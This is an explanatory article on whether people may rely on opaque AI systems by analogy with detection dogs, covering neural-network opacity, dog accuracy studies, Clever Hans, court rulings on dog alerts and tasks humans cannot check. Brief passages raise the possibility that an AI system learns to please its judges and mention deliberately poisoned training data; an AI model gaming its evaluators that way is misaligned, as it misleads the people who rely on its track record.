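# The dog's sense of smell: whether we may rely on AI systems for tasks humans cannot check

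## The argument from the dog's sense of smell

The argument from the dog's sense of smell is an argument by analogy about when people may rely on artificial intelligence (AI). Customs officers, police and rescue teams act on the signals of detection dogs, although no handler can smell what the dog smells or say how the dog picks it out. Even scientists still do not know how the sense of smell works, according to Vox's podcast episode *No one nose*. People who use the argument hold that if an AI system outperforms humans at some task and its record is good enough, we may likewise act on its answers without knowing how it reached them.

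The version about smell seems to have no single author. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. We rightly rely on detection dogs for a task that we can neither do ourselves nor explain.
2. What justifies this reliance is the dogs' demonstrated reliability, not any understanding of how they do it.
3. Some AI systems have demonstrated reliability of the same kind.
4. So we may rely on those systems without understanding them.

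Premise 1 depends on how often real dogs are wrong, especially in tests where the handler does not know the answer. Premise 2 is a philosophical claim, which its defenders call computational reliabilism. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes this as the view that researchers may believe an algorithm's results if it yields trustworthy results most of the time. Critics ask whether reliability is enough without reasons, and whether a patient or a defendant has a right to reasons even if it is. Premise 3 raises the questions of what a past record can prove and what "demonstrated" could mean for a task whose answers no human can check.

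The step to 4 also needs the assumption, usually unstated, that only a dog's record justifies relying on it. If people are right to rely on dogs partly because, for example, a dog has no stake in what its examiners believe, then an AI system with an equally good record might still not justify the same reliance. It therefore matters whether a system can learn to please its judges, and whether indirect checks, explanations or study of its inner workings can provide evidence that a record doesn't.

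### The terms

A system's output is the answer it gives, and its process is how it reaches that answer. When a dog sits down beside a suitcase, the sitting is the output, and an officer can check it by opening the suitcase. The process that led from smelling to sitting stays hidden. A pension forecast in a spreadsheet is the reverse case, because anyone can follow the formulas but nobody can check the figure for 2060 until 2060. The dog argument starts from a case where the process is hidden but the output can be checked. People sometimes extend it to cases where neither can be checked, and it has much less support there.

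Reliance means acting on an output without redoing the work, as when an officer waves through a bag that the dog ignored. Reliability is how often a system is right on a stated kind of task under stated conditions, and a track record is a set of past outputs whose correctness somebody has established. Trust usually means something more than reliance, though writers disagree about what. A hiker relies on a compass, but a parent who leaves a child with a neighbour also trusts the neighbour, and would feel betrayed if the neighbour wandered off. The philosopher Sam Barron separates reliance from several kinds of trust in *AI, reliability and trust* (Philosopher's Zone, 2025). The four steps above concern only reliance, so showing that nobody can trust a machine in the fuller sense would not by itself refute them.

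An explanation is a statement to a person about why a system gave a particular output. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that its scoring system turned her down because she missed two payments. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, or the degree to which people can understand them. For example, a researcher might find the part of the scoring network that responds to missed payments. The bank can give its explanation without anyone having studied the network, and the explanation may be wrong. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) defends the usefulness of a popular family of tools that approximate a system's reasoning from its earlier inputs and outputs, while granting that the approximation need not match what the system computed.

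### Why a network is opaque when every number in it is visible

Many of the systems in this debate are neural networks, which programmers do not write rule by rule. A network takes in numbers, for instance the brightness of each dot in an X-ray, and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and applies a simple rule to the sum. A common rule replaces anything negative with zero. A unit with two inputs then computes

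max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights and b the constant. With inputs 0.2 and 0.9, weights 1.5 and −0.5, and a constant of 0.1, the sum is 0.30 − 0.45 + 0.10 = −0.05, so the unit passes on a zero. Anybody with a pencil can do this. The numbers that come out of the last layer are the answer, perhaps 0.93 for "tumour".

A program sets the network's weights. Engineers typically start with random weights and run the network on examples with known answers. After each batch, the program measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After many repetitions the network performs well, but its makers have had only "limited influence" on how it solves the problem, as *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) puts it. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) points out that the network may have extracted patterns that nobody was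 looking for and nobody can explain.

It is therefore slightly inaccurate to call a neural network a "black box". Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that a network is a list of billions of numbers combined by very simple arithmetic, and that researchers can see all the weights and intermediate results. "We just don't know what any of it means," he said. For instance, we can read the weight of −0.5 in the example above, but what it contributes to the final answer depends on the other weights, and a real network may have billions of those. Still, we have no such complete list of numbers for a dog's brain, so the analogy may understate what people could reasonably ask of an AI system.

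Hatherley and colleagues distinguish two kinds of opacity, following Anders Søgaard. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data produced the weights, because learning algorithms are highly sensitive to small changes in the data, even in the order of the examples. Inference opacity means that experts cannot say why a given input leads to a given output, for instance why the network classed one skin lesion as malignant and another as benign, because the network has millions of weights, more than a person can hold in mind. A dog is opaque in both ways, since its trainer cannot say how months of rewards produced the skill, and its handler cannot say why it sat down at a particular bag. Removing one kind of opacity would not remove the other, so a doctor with a complete history of the training would still not know why the network classed her patient's lesion as it did.

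The dog argument does not justify keeping a program secret, because a secret process could be disclosed. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* takes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a program that courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending. Its documentation suggests that it is simple enough to understand, but its owner keeps it proprietary.

### Arguments from animals to AI

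Several writers have compared AI with animals, for different purposes. Heather Roff, a former animal trainer who studies how people use AI, does so in *How Understanding Animals Can Help Us Maximize Artificial Intelligence*, a Scientific American essay that first ran in The Conversation. Trainers teach a dog to sit on command by rewarding it with praise and treats, and engineers who use reinforcement learning do much the same with a feedback signal. Roff uses this similarity mainly to argue for lower expectations of AI. Nobody expects the dog to grasp the concept of "good", and she thinks it is too much to expect a self-driving car to solve the ethical problems of an emergency.

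Roff's most useful example is an oven buzzer that goes off every time the trainer says "sit". The dog comes to associate sitting with the buzzer as well as the word. She calls this an "accidental reinforcement" and advises engineers to look for the same thing when an AI system misbehaves. The example is also a problem for premise 2. A dog that always sits when it hears the word and buzzer together has a perfect record, but it may have learned the wrong thing, and no test that includes the buzzer will reveal this.

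Silberzahn (2023), in *What a dog can teach you about the dangers of AI*, comes nearer to the argument's conclusion. It says that over many years people have made the dog into a specialised intelligence for herding, guiding and guarding, which is remarkably useful even though we do not know how it works and it can be very dangerous. *Travels with Maja*, a blog post from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), recommends that users of language models adjust their expectations as dog owners do, accepting extraordinary abilities alongside plain stupidity. Neither piece depends on the dog's sense of smell. The closest parallel to that part of the argument comes from the roboticist Hod Lipson, who in a Scientific American article compared AI to an alien species whose eyes have receptors for a fourth colour and which could hardly explain to us what it sees. The comparison did not reassure Lipson,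 who thought that people were "losing ground" to the algorithms.

The fullest treatment is Nathan Wood's *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026). Wood wants soldiers, and professionals in other high-stakes fields such as medicine, to see themselves as "handlers" of opaque AI systems instead of users. He compares these systems to combat assault dogs, which are highly trained and usually reliable but can act against their handlers' wishes.

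Wood begins with trust, which he thinks regulators treat too simply. He adopts a scheme by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who studied how ordinary people use words for trust and found four components: reliability and capability, which make up performance trust, and sincerity and ethics, which make up moral trust. A system can have some of these and lack others. A targeting system, for example, might find and hit vehicles every time while taking no account of the civilians beside them. Wood argues that none of the four components requires transparency. If a military system worked as intended across very many test conditions, people would call it capable and reliable whether or not they could follow its steps. They already trust one another without seeing into each other's minds. So far, this argument is close to premise 2.

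But Wood emphasizes familiarity most. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows far more about why animals do what they do, and pilots develop a sense that something is wrong with an aircraft before they can say what. Wood therefore argues that handlers should be present while engineers train the system, see its mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, they are responsible for what it does and must not use it when that would be unlawful or too dangerous. Afterwards, they should help repair and retrain it.

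The pet owners' greater trust in their animals is weak support for this, because it does not show that the trust is justified. Wood concedes in a note that trust based on familiarity may not lead to good predictions without some technical knowledge. He also assumes from the outset that any system fit for deployment is already predictable enough to satisfy the laws of war. On that assumption, familiarity can add to demonstrated reliability but cannot replace it. In his conclusion, however, Wood calls for trust built on an intimate feel for the system instead of an academic understanding of how reliable it is. Premise 2 does not support that. Researchers could measure whether experienced handlers predict a system's errors better than newcomers do, but Wood's argument is conceptual and does not rest on such a measurement.

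Wood acknowledges several differences between dogs and AI systems. A fault in networked software can spread across many weapons, whereas one dog's mistake doesn't spread to other dogs. Handlers also have to watch for different signs, because AI systems err through programming faults, electronic warfare, or bad and even deliberately poisoned training data, rather than through fear or frenzy. An AI system's mistake may point to a larger failing, while a dog's tends to belong to particular circumstances. Wood also worries that people will become attached to machines, and recalls a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot that was supposed to be expendable. He doubts that an AI system could be sincere in the way a dog can, and he concedes that the familiar image of a dog might lead people to scrutinize AI less.

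The point about networks bears most directly on premise 3. Testers can build up a record much faster with identical copies of a system than with one animal, but the copies also share any faults the tests missed. Someone also has to recognise the system's mistakes, a difficulty Wood does not need to face in his military examples. A handler can learn about a system by watching it mistake a bus for a tank, but where no human could tell a right answer from a wrong one, the handler can become familiar with little except the system's manner.

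von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, starts from more doubt about whether opaque systems can meet the usual criteria for trustworthiness. His conclusion is not far from Wood's, though: the thing to make worthy of trust is the whole arrangement of people and institutions around the system, rather than just the artifact.

### Hinton's surgeon

On 20 February 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar argument on Twitter that did not involve animals. Blunt quotes the post in *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*. Hinton asked readers to imagine having cancer and choosing between a black-box AI surgeon that cures 90% of its patients but cannot explain how it works and a human surgeon who cures 80%. He asked: "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?"

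The question is a strong objection to banning opaque systems outright, since on these figures a ban would mean ten fewer patients cured in every hundred. Hatherley (2025), in *Data over dialogue*, sets out the suggestion that preferring a less accurate but more interpretable system may itself be a "lethal prejudice". The human surgeon is not transparent either. In an example reported in the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, Hinton uses a handwritten number to show that both people and networks recognise things without being able to explain how. Blunt agrees that a surgeon's account of a decision is partly a story told in hindsight.

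The AI researcher Kate Crawford replied to Hinton by asking about the other 10%. If the training data contained too many white men, the AI surgeon might do consistently worse for Black people and women, so the better choice of surgeon could depend on the patient. Suppose, for example, that the AI surgeon cures 95% of patients with common tumours, who make up four-fifths of the total, and 70% of the rest, for an average of 90%. If the human surgeon cures 80% of both groups, a patient with an uncommon tumour should choose the human.

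Blunt points out that the two averages are compatible with different patterns of failure. Both surgeons may fail on the most severe cases, and the human on some milder ones too, in which case everyone should go to the AI. Or the AI may fail on atypical tumours and the human on small ones, in which case sending each patient to whichever surgeon is better at that kind of tumour could beat 90%. The human figure is also an average over many surgical teams, some of which may outperform the AI. If the overall rates are all that anyone has, Blunt would pick the AI surgeon. This analysis requires only outcomes sorted by kind of patient, not a look inside the network. So the objection does not refute premise 2 but makes it more demanding, since a record justifies reliance only for the kinds of case it covers.

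Hinton's figures are hypothetical, and supporting premise 3 requires real ones. Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* reports a 2019 study of a deep-learning system (a network with many layers) that predicts from mammograms who will develop breast cancer over five years. The study drew on about 40,000 women, and the system substantially outperformed the standard method on a test set of about 4,000 of them. The study only compared the two methods on past data, so it does not show that a hospital does better by using the system.

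*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that high-stakes situations in which a system is demonstrably more reliable than human experts occur rarely, if at all, and are difficult to establish. The dog argument requires somewhat less, since we don't compare the dog's accuracy with the customs officer's. But it does require that someone has counted the errors. This was possible in the mammogram study because researchers could check whether cancer appeared within five years, just as one can check whether a suitcase holds the drug.

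## How detection dogs are tested and how often they are wrong

Researchers have measured how often detection dogs are wrong, and premise 1 depends on the results. Accuracy ranges from nearly perfect to no better than guessing, depending on the dog, the target and how people run the test.

### What a dog learns

Dogs owe much of their sense of smell to anatomy. Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025), in *Explosive detection canines in the field*, report that dogs have nearly 300 million olfactory receptors. *Olfactory Science and Technology in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports that they can detect some compounds at a few parts per trillion. Bird (1996), in *An Examination of the Training and Reliability of the Narcotics Detection Dog*, found that experts disagreed about whether dogs' main advantage is detecting faint traces or telling similar odours apart, and suspected it was some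 of both.

Trainers also cannot be sure what a dog will treat as the same smell. *Canine Olfaction* (2021), a review, describes an experiment with dogs that had learned to detect potassium chlorate, an ingredient of some explosives. When researchers gave them four explosive mixtures containing it, 87% of the dogs missed at least one. Handlers therefore can't assume that a dog that detects potassium chlorate will also detect every mixture containing it.

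Dogs learn to find drugs by association. In the method Bird describes, which he learned from the Rhode Island State Police, the trainer plays with the dog using a towel, then wraps a drug in the towel and plays fetch. Once the dog connects the towel with the drug's smell, the trainer hides the drug alone. The dog searches, apparently expecting its toy, and gets the toy when it finds the drug. Training the dog takes two to six weeks. The dog and handler then need ten to sixteen weeks together, because the handler has to learn how that dog behaves when it smells a drug.

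This procedure doesn't guarantee that the dog learns the smell of the drug rather than the smell of something that usually comes with it. The same problem arose in Roff's oven buzzer example, and it may happen in practice. When Karpinsky and colleagues tested explosives dogs, Sharpie marker pens and anti-static bags set off false alerts most often. Trainers label their containers with the pens and store explosives in the bags.

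### Certification

Most working dogs have to pass a certification test, in which examiners hide targets in some places and leave others blank. In *Insights from the field*, Sucher, Medrano and colleagues (2026) surveyed American handlers of explosives dogs, and 62 completed the questionnaire. Certification was compulsory for 92% of those who answered, but 26% used no formal training guide. Some handlers they interviewed thought routine training was too easy and left teams overconfident.

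Tests differ in how many mistakes they allow. Idaho requires drug dogs to find everything with no false alerts. A national standard for explosives dogs, published in 2022, requires a team to find at least 90% of the targets and to alert falsely at fewer than 10% of the blank or distracting items. Karpinsky and colleagues ran 56 working teams through that standard's searches at three sites in the United States. The teams searched rooms, vehicles, parcels and luggage for six explosives, among distractors such as shampoo, coffee grounds and taco seasoning. They also did some more realistic searches, for instance of people carrying bags.

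None of the 54 teams that completed at least a full day would have passed. The best found 88% of the explosives, with a false alert rate of 6%. Seven others found more than 70%, and fifteen found less than 35%.

These figures probably understate what dogs can do. Four of the six explosives are expensive or hard to obtain, so many teams had rarely trained with them. At the first site, the researchers taped the parcels shut, which many teams had never practised with, and only 5% of teams found one of the explosives on the first day, compared with 67% on the second. Heat and fatigue may also have affected the results. But a real bomber would presumably tape the box too, and the dogs were already working in detection. The test also seems to measure something useful, since the teams that did well on the standard searches mostly did well on the realistic ones.

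Forensic scientists call this a black box study, because it measures how often practitioners are right without examining how they do it. It puts premise 2 into practice. The results here were fairly discouraging, which is a point in the method's favour. People had been relying on these dogs, and counting errors revealed a problem without anyone having to understand how a dog's nose works.

### Testing when nobody in the room knows the answer

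The handlers in that study did not know where the explosives were, but the evaluators did, and Karpinsky and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators may have given unintentional hints. A double-blind test removes this possibility because no one present knows the right answer.

*Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability* (2026) describes how to run a double-blind test with explosives dogs. The dog and handler enter a container with several boxes, one of which holds the target. The handler turns away so that his posture cannot guide the dog. An operator, who doesn't know the right box either, watches by video and enters the number of the box where the dog signals. The software shows a green or red light only after the operator has entered the number. On green the handler rewards the dog, and on red he leads it out in silence. If the dog searches the boxes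 twice without signalling, the testers record a miss.

Medical researchers have used double-blind tests to check whether dogs can smell disease. In *Trained dogs can detect the odor of Parkinson's disease*, Rooney, Barran, Guest and colleagues (2025) trained two dogs for 38 to 53 weeks on 205 skin swabs from people with and without Parkinson's. They then tested the dogs on 100 new swabs, 40 from patients and 60 from controls. The patients had not yet taken Parkinson's medication, so the dogs could not have been smelling the medicine. The samples came from 25 National Health Service sites, according to the medical reference service epocrates, so the dogs are less likely to have learned the smell of one clinic.

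One dog had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, and the other had 80% and 98%. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. The second dog therefore found 32 of the 40 patients and raised one false alarm among the 60 controls.

The trial is good evidence that Parkinson's has a smell and that these two dogs could detect it, but weaker evidence about dogs in general. Parkinson's has no definitive test, so the trial measured the dogs against doctors' diagnoses, which can be wrong. Parkinson's News Today reports that the researchers do not see dogs as diagnostic tools.

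Joy Milne, a retired Scottish nurse, noticed a change in her husband's smell years before doctors diagnosed him with Parkinson's. In a University of Bristol announcement, Perdita Barran, a chemist at the University of Manchester who co-authored the trial, credits Milne with inspiring the work. Barran's group analysed sebum, the oily substance on the skin, with mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass. They found compounds whose amounts differ between people with and without the disease. Milne's ability led chemists to something a machine can measure without her, and nobody had to explain first how she did it. This is an attractive way to use an ability that nobody understands, but it requires something measurable to find.

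Other trials have gone badly. *Key considerations for the experimental training and evaluation of cancer odour detection* (2014) reports an attempt to train ten dogs to recognise prostate cancer from urine. Only two learned to tell cancer samples from controls in training, where they might have met some of the samples before. The researchers then tested both dogs double-blind on samples they had never smelled. One alerted to 25% of the cancer samples and 25% of the controls, no better than guessing. The other alerted to 13% of the cancer samples and 29% of the controls. Anyone who had seen only the training results would have thought that both dogs could smell cancer, but they may have memorised individual samples.

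### Why a good dog can be wrong most of the time it alerts

Testers measure a dog's sensitivity and specificity on samples they already know to be positive or negative. An officer knows that the dog has alerted and wants to know whether the alert is right. The chance that it is right depends on sensitivity, specificity and the base rate, which is how common the thing the dog is looking for is among everything it examines.

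Suppose a dog has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and sniffs 2,000 samples. If half of them are positive, it alerts to 900 of the 1,000 positive samples and to 50 of the 1,000 others. Then 900 of its 950 alerts are right, or about 95%. If only 1% are positive, it alerts to 18 of the 20 positive samples and to 99 of the 1,980 others. Now only 18 of its 117 alerts are right, or about 15%. In general,

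share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The dog is equally good in both cases, but it has many more chances to give a false alert when almost every sample is negative. The samples it ignores, however, are more likely to be truly negative. At a base rate of 1%, only 2 of the 1,883 samples it ignores are positive.

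In the Parkinson's trial, 40% of the samples came from patients. If a clinic used the same dogs to screen a population in which 1% had the disease, about 29% of the better dog's alerts would be correct, and about 7% of the other dog's. The alerts could still be useful if doctors had a good second test, but an alert alone would be fairly weak evidence that a patient had the disease.

Explosives dogs work at far lower base rates than this. One handler told Sucher and colleagues about searching some 500 cars, none of which contained explosives. A dog with a specificity of 95% would give about 25 false alerts in such a search. People may be right to accept the delays these cause to avoid missing a bomb that could kill people. Karpinsky and colleagues make the same point about the teams at their second site, which had both the most correct alerts and the most false ones. The dogs on those teams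 may have had no better sense of smell than the others, and the teams may just have been readier to call an alert. So whether a dog is reliable enough depends on how many mistakes of each kind it makes and how much harm each kind does.

### Clever Hans and the handler's beliefs

In early twentieth-century Germany, many people believed that a horse called Clever Hans could do arithmetic, because he tapped out answers to questions with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to tiny, unintentional movements in the posture and faces of his trainer and the onlookers. Hans therefore succeeded only on questions that someone present could already answer. AI systems that learn from people's approval raise a related worry.

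Dogs are very good at reading people, so their handlers could cue them in the same way. Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) tested this with 18 drug and explosives teams in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*. They used a church because it was unlikely ever to have held drugs or explosives (UC Davis Health, 2011). They told the handlers that each of four rooms might contain up to three targets, and that red paper would mark the spot in two of them. None of the rooms contained a target. One room had only the paper, one had only hidden decoys (sausages and tennis balls), one had decoys marked with paper, and one had neither. Each team searched every room twice.

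Every alert was therefore false, and the handlers reported 225 of them. According to AviationPros, 21 of the 144 searches produced no alert, so 85% produced at least one. The handlers reported more alerts at the red paper than at the sausages and tennis balls, so the handlers' false beliefs had more effect than real temptations for the dogs.

The 85% is not the error rate of police dogs, although people sometimes cite it as one. The researchers had led the handlers to expect drugs or explosives in every room, including the one with no paper and no decoys. That may be why the average number of alerts did not differ between the rooms, although their locations did. Lit and colleagues also recorded what the handlers reported, not what the dogs did. Some dogs may have responded to their handlers' cues, and some handlers may have seen an alert because they expected one, but either mistake could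 lead the police to search someone's car.

DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, followed this up without deceiving anyone. They had 20 professional and 39 sport teams search three areas, the third of which had no target. Half the handlers knew there were two targets in all and one area was blank, and the rest knew neither fact. The two groups had similar rates of false alerts. In a second experiment, the teams were about as accurate when the judge faced the wall as when she knew where the target was and watched them.

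This result is reassuring about cueing, though not conclusive. Each group had only ten professional teams, and in a questionnaire afterwards the informed handlers said they had expected a target in the empty area about as much as the others did, so the information may hardly have changed what they believed. The dogs' accuracy is still a concern, because 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the sport teams gave a false alert in the empty area.

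A dog's results also depend on its handler. In *You Are Not My Handler!* (2018), nine dogs each worked with two handlers. They found significantly fewer targets with one of the handlers, and three did not work for him at all. A handler interviewed by Sucher and colleagues contrasted dogs with guns, which fire the same way whoever picks them up. A track record therefore applies to a dog and handler together, and people who cite it for the dog alone are claiming too much.

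The ADE 651 shows what can happen when buyers skip the blind test. It was a hand-held "bomb detector", little more than a swivelling aerial on a plastic handle, which a British company sold to security forces in Iraq and elsewhere. It could not detect anything. A slight tilt of the hand would swing the aerial, so an officer who already suspected a car could easily make it point there without meaning to. Iraqi forces relied on the device at checkpoints, and in 2013 a British court convicted the seller, James McCormick, of fraud.

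The company explained the device in terms of magnetism and ions, which is a more complete explanation than anyone has for a dog. Buyers who demanded an explanation would have got one. But if they had hidden explosives in one of ten boxes without telling the operator which one, a few dozen trials would have shown that the device did no better than chance. This strongly supports premise 2. Experience at the checkpoint could not have replaced the test, because nearly all cars carry no bomb, so a device that never pointed at anything would have been right about almost every car.

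### When the court has to decide whether the dog was right

To search a car without consent, American police need probable cause, which roughly means a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. Courts have therefore had to decide when a dog's alert is enough to establish it. The leading case is *Florida v. Harris* (2013), in which Justice Elena Kagan wrote the opinion for a unanimous Supreme Court (available on FindLaw).

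In 2006 a police dog called Aldo alerted at the door handle of Clayton Harris's truck. Aldo's handler, William Wheetley, found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but he did find ingredients for making methamphetamine. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again, Aldo alerted again, and Wheetley found nothing of interest. Florida's highest court held that the state could not show Aldo to be reliable without records of his performance in the field, including his false alerts, but Wheetley had recorded only the alerts that led to arrests.

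The Supreme Court reversed this decision. Kagan argued that field records are a poor measure of a dog's reliability. If a dog ignores a car with drugs in it, the police don't search the car and never learn of the mistake. If it alerts and the police find nothing, it may still have been right, because the drugs were too well hidden or had been there earlier and left a smell. "A detection dog recognizes an odor, not a drug," she wrote. In a controlled test, the examiners know where the drugs are, so they can count both kinds of error. The Court held that good results in certification or training can be enough for probable cause, unless the defendant gives a reason to doubt them. Nobody asked for an explanation of how Aldo reached his decisions, though people sometimes demand this of machines.

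Kagan is right that an empty car doesn't prove the dog wrong. But a controlled test is reliable only if it is well designed. In the weekly exercises that helped establish Aldo's reliability, Wheetley hid the drugs himself, so he knew where Aldo should alert. Harris's lawyers complained to the Supreme Court about the lack of blind testing, but the Court refused to consider the complaint because they had not raised it at trial.

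The test shows whether a dog responds to the smell of drugs, but probable cause concerns whether there is evidence in the car. If the smell often lingers after the drugs have gone, a dog could have a perfect test record and still lead officers to search many cars that contain no drugs. Kagan answered that a good dog's alert usually makes it likely enough that officers will find drugs or other evidence. This may well be true, but one would need field records to check it.

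The Idaho Supreme Court considered such records in January 2026 in *State of Idaho v. Joshua J. Barritt*, a unanimous opinion by Justice Brody (2026). Deputy Stephen Craig had stopped Barritt for speeding and improper lane changes. Craig's dog, Payk, alerted near the driver's door, and Craig found methamphetamine. To keep his certificate, Payk had to find every target in a controlled test with no false alerts. But police reports for the previous fifteen days showed that only three of his seven alerts in the field (43%) had led to drugs or related evidence. One of those three was the alert on Barritt's car, so the count before that stop was two out of six.

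Craig did not regard the other four as mistakes. In one car, he said, he could smell marijuana himself. Another car had several air fresheners, and its driver had a history of marijuana use. A third driver said his brother, who also used the car, smoked marijuana. In the fourth case Craig learned nothing from the occupants, but a search of local records convinced him that they had a long drug history. The court accepted the certificate as proof of Payk's reliability, noted that Barritt had not challenged the dog's training, and upheld the conviction.

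Craig may have been right about all four cars, but other explanations fit equally well, and seven alerts are too few to say much either way. With three successes in seven, the true success rate could plausibly be anything from about 10% to about 80%. Suppose a dog alerts falsely at one blank spot in ten. It would still get through a certification test with ten blank spots without a mistake about 35% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). If the same dog then sniffed 100 cars, ten of which held drugs, and found all ten, it would also alert to about nine empty ones. About half its alerts would lead to drugs, which is close to Payk's record, even if none of the empty cars had a lingering smell. Cueing by the handler could produce similar numbers.

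Except for the car where Craig smelled marijuana himself, nobody could later find out which explanation was true. The smell, if there was one, had gone, and a driver's history of drug use doesn't show that his car smelled of drugs that day. So even a dog gives some answers that people cannot check. An officer can search a car for drugs, but often only another dog can check whether there is, or recently was, a smell of drugs.

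When a search finds nothing, handlers and courts tend to defend the dog by moving from the first claim to the second. An example Kagan quotes from a police manual suggests that this is sometimes justified. Four skiers smoke in a parked car and leave, and a dog correctly alerts five minutes later. But an officer who makes this move after every empty search will never record a false alert, however many the dog gives. Kagan thought police forces have a strong incentive to train their dogs well, because inaccurate dogs waste their time. That incentive is weaker in a force that doesn't count an empty car as a mistake.

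Idaho's courts do sometimes look further. In an earlier case, *State v. Pendleton* (2023), a video suggested that a dog called Edo might have been alerting just to get a treat. The trial judge ordered the state to hand over four months of field records, including video of every sniff, and the Idaho Supreme Court agreed. Brody said Barritt's case was different because Barritt had questioned only how often Payk's alerts led to drugs, not whether Payk was responding to a smell.

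## What it means that humans cannot check a task

An officer can check a dog's answer by opening the suitcase, but for most of the cars where Craig found nothing, nobody will ever know whether Payk had smelled drugs. When people say that humans "cannot check" an AI system's work, they may mean a case like the suitcase, a case like the empty cars, or something in between. The difference matters for premise 3, because people can demonstrate that a system is reliable only if they can count its errors.

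### Five cases

| What people can do | Example | Available check | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm each answer at once | The factors of a large number | Multiply them | Seconds |
| Confirm each answer later | A weather forecast, or a suspected tumour | Wait for the weather, or take a biopsy | Days or weeks |
| Confirm answers only in aggregate | A 20% risk of a heart attack within ten years | Count the heart attacks among many patients with that score | Ten years |
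| Confirm answers only at great cost | A million documents sorted for a lawsuit | Have lawyers reread a random sample | Days or weeks |
| Confirm nothing in time | Whether a safety method will work on an AI system far more capable than any yet built | Indirect evidence only | Longer than the decision can wait |

Finding by hand that 8,051 is 83 × 97 takes a while, but confirming it by multiplying takes only seconds. No publicly known method can factor numbers with many hundreds of digits in a practical amount of time on an ordinary computer, yet a laptop can multiply the factors almost instantly. If an opaque system factored such numbers, its users would not need a track record to rely on it, because they could check every answer and discard the wrong ones.

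A biopsy also settles individual cases, but a doctor has to decide whether to order one before seeing the result. Doctors tend to biopsy the lumps that look suspicious, so they learn about a system's false alarms within weeks, but about the tumours it missed only when those tumours grow. Kagan noticed the same problem with cars that the police never search.

A single outcome cannot show whether a risk score was right, because a patient with a 20% risk may or may not have a heart attack. But if 1,000 patients each have a score of 20%, about 200 of them should have heart attacks. This is a weak check by itself. If 200 in every 1,000 patients have heart attacks overall, a system that gives everybody a score of 20% will pass, though its scores are useless for deciding whom to treat. Researchers therefore also have to check that patients with high scores have more heart attacks than patients with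 low ones.

Sampling has a different limitation. Suppose lawyers reread 500 of the million documents and find ten in the wrong pile. They can estimate that the system misfiled about 2%, or 20,000 documents, but they don't know which ones. That may be good enough for a lawsuit, but it wouldn't be if one misfiled document could cause a disaster.

Whether a check comes in time depends on when the decision must be made, as well as on the task. A pension fund that has to set its contributions now can't wait until 2060 to check its forecast. The effort a check takes can also change, as it has in mathematics.

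### Retinas and X-rays

In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a deep-learning system could identify a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye specialists could not do this. The researchers trained the system on data from 284,335 patients and tested it on two separate groups of 12,026 and 999. Its area under the curve was 0.97, which means that if we pick a man and a woman at random, the system will rate the man's photograph as more likely to be male 97% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time.

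Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported something similar in 2022. Their models predicted patients' self-reported race from X-rays, with scores between 0.91 and 0.99, although radiologists cannot see race in an X-ray. The researchers could not find an explanation. Body mass index, for example, predicted race barely better than chance. The models even worked on images that the researchers had filtered until a person could hardly make anything out.

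These results belong in the top row of the table because researchers could check the predictions just by comparing them with the patients' records, which listed sex and race. The recorded race was what patients had reported, so the check shows that the models could predict those reports, not that they found a biological category.

In 2021, Edward Korot and colleagues trained another model on 84,743 retinal photographs from UK Biobank, a large health database. It classified 86.5% of further photographs from the same database correctly, but only 78.6% of 252 photographs from an eye hospital. Among the hospital photographs, it was correct for 85.4% of healthy eyes and 69.4% of eyes with disease at the fovea, the part of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. This suggests the model was using something near the fovea.

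Parsa Delavari and colleagues (2023) used pictures of what influenced a neural network to draw up 14 hypotheses about how male and female retinas differ, then tested these on new photographs. Five held up through two rounds of testing, including that male eyes have a longer network of blood vessels. The researchers then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had been guessing before and did significantly better afterwards. People may therefore be able to learn a task they cannot do now, once someone finds out what to look for.

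William Lotter (2024) found that the way hospitals took and processed X-rays influenced the models' predictions of race. As with Roff's oven buzzer, nobody could have learned this from the labels, which show only whether an answer is right.

### Proofs that nobody has read

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 sets of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it thought significant. Only some of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer had checked.

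Mathematicians ordinarily check a proof by reading it, which is slow. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether research-level proofs are correct without expert review. No mathematician can personally check every result, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". The article presents the programming language Lean as a way to avoid this problem.

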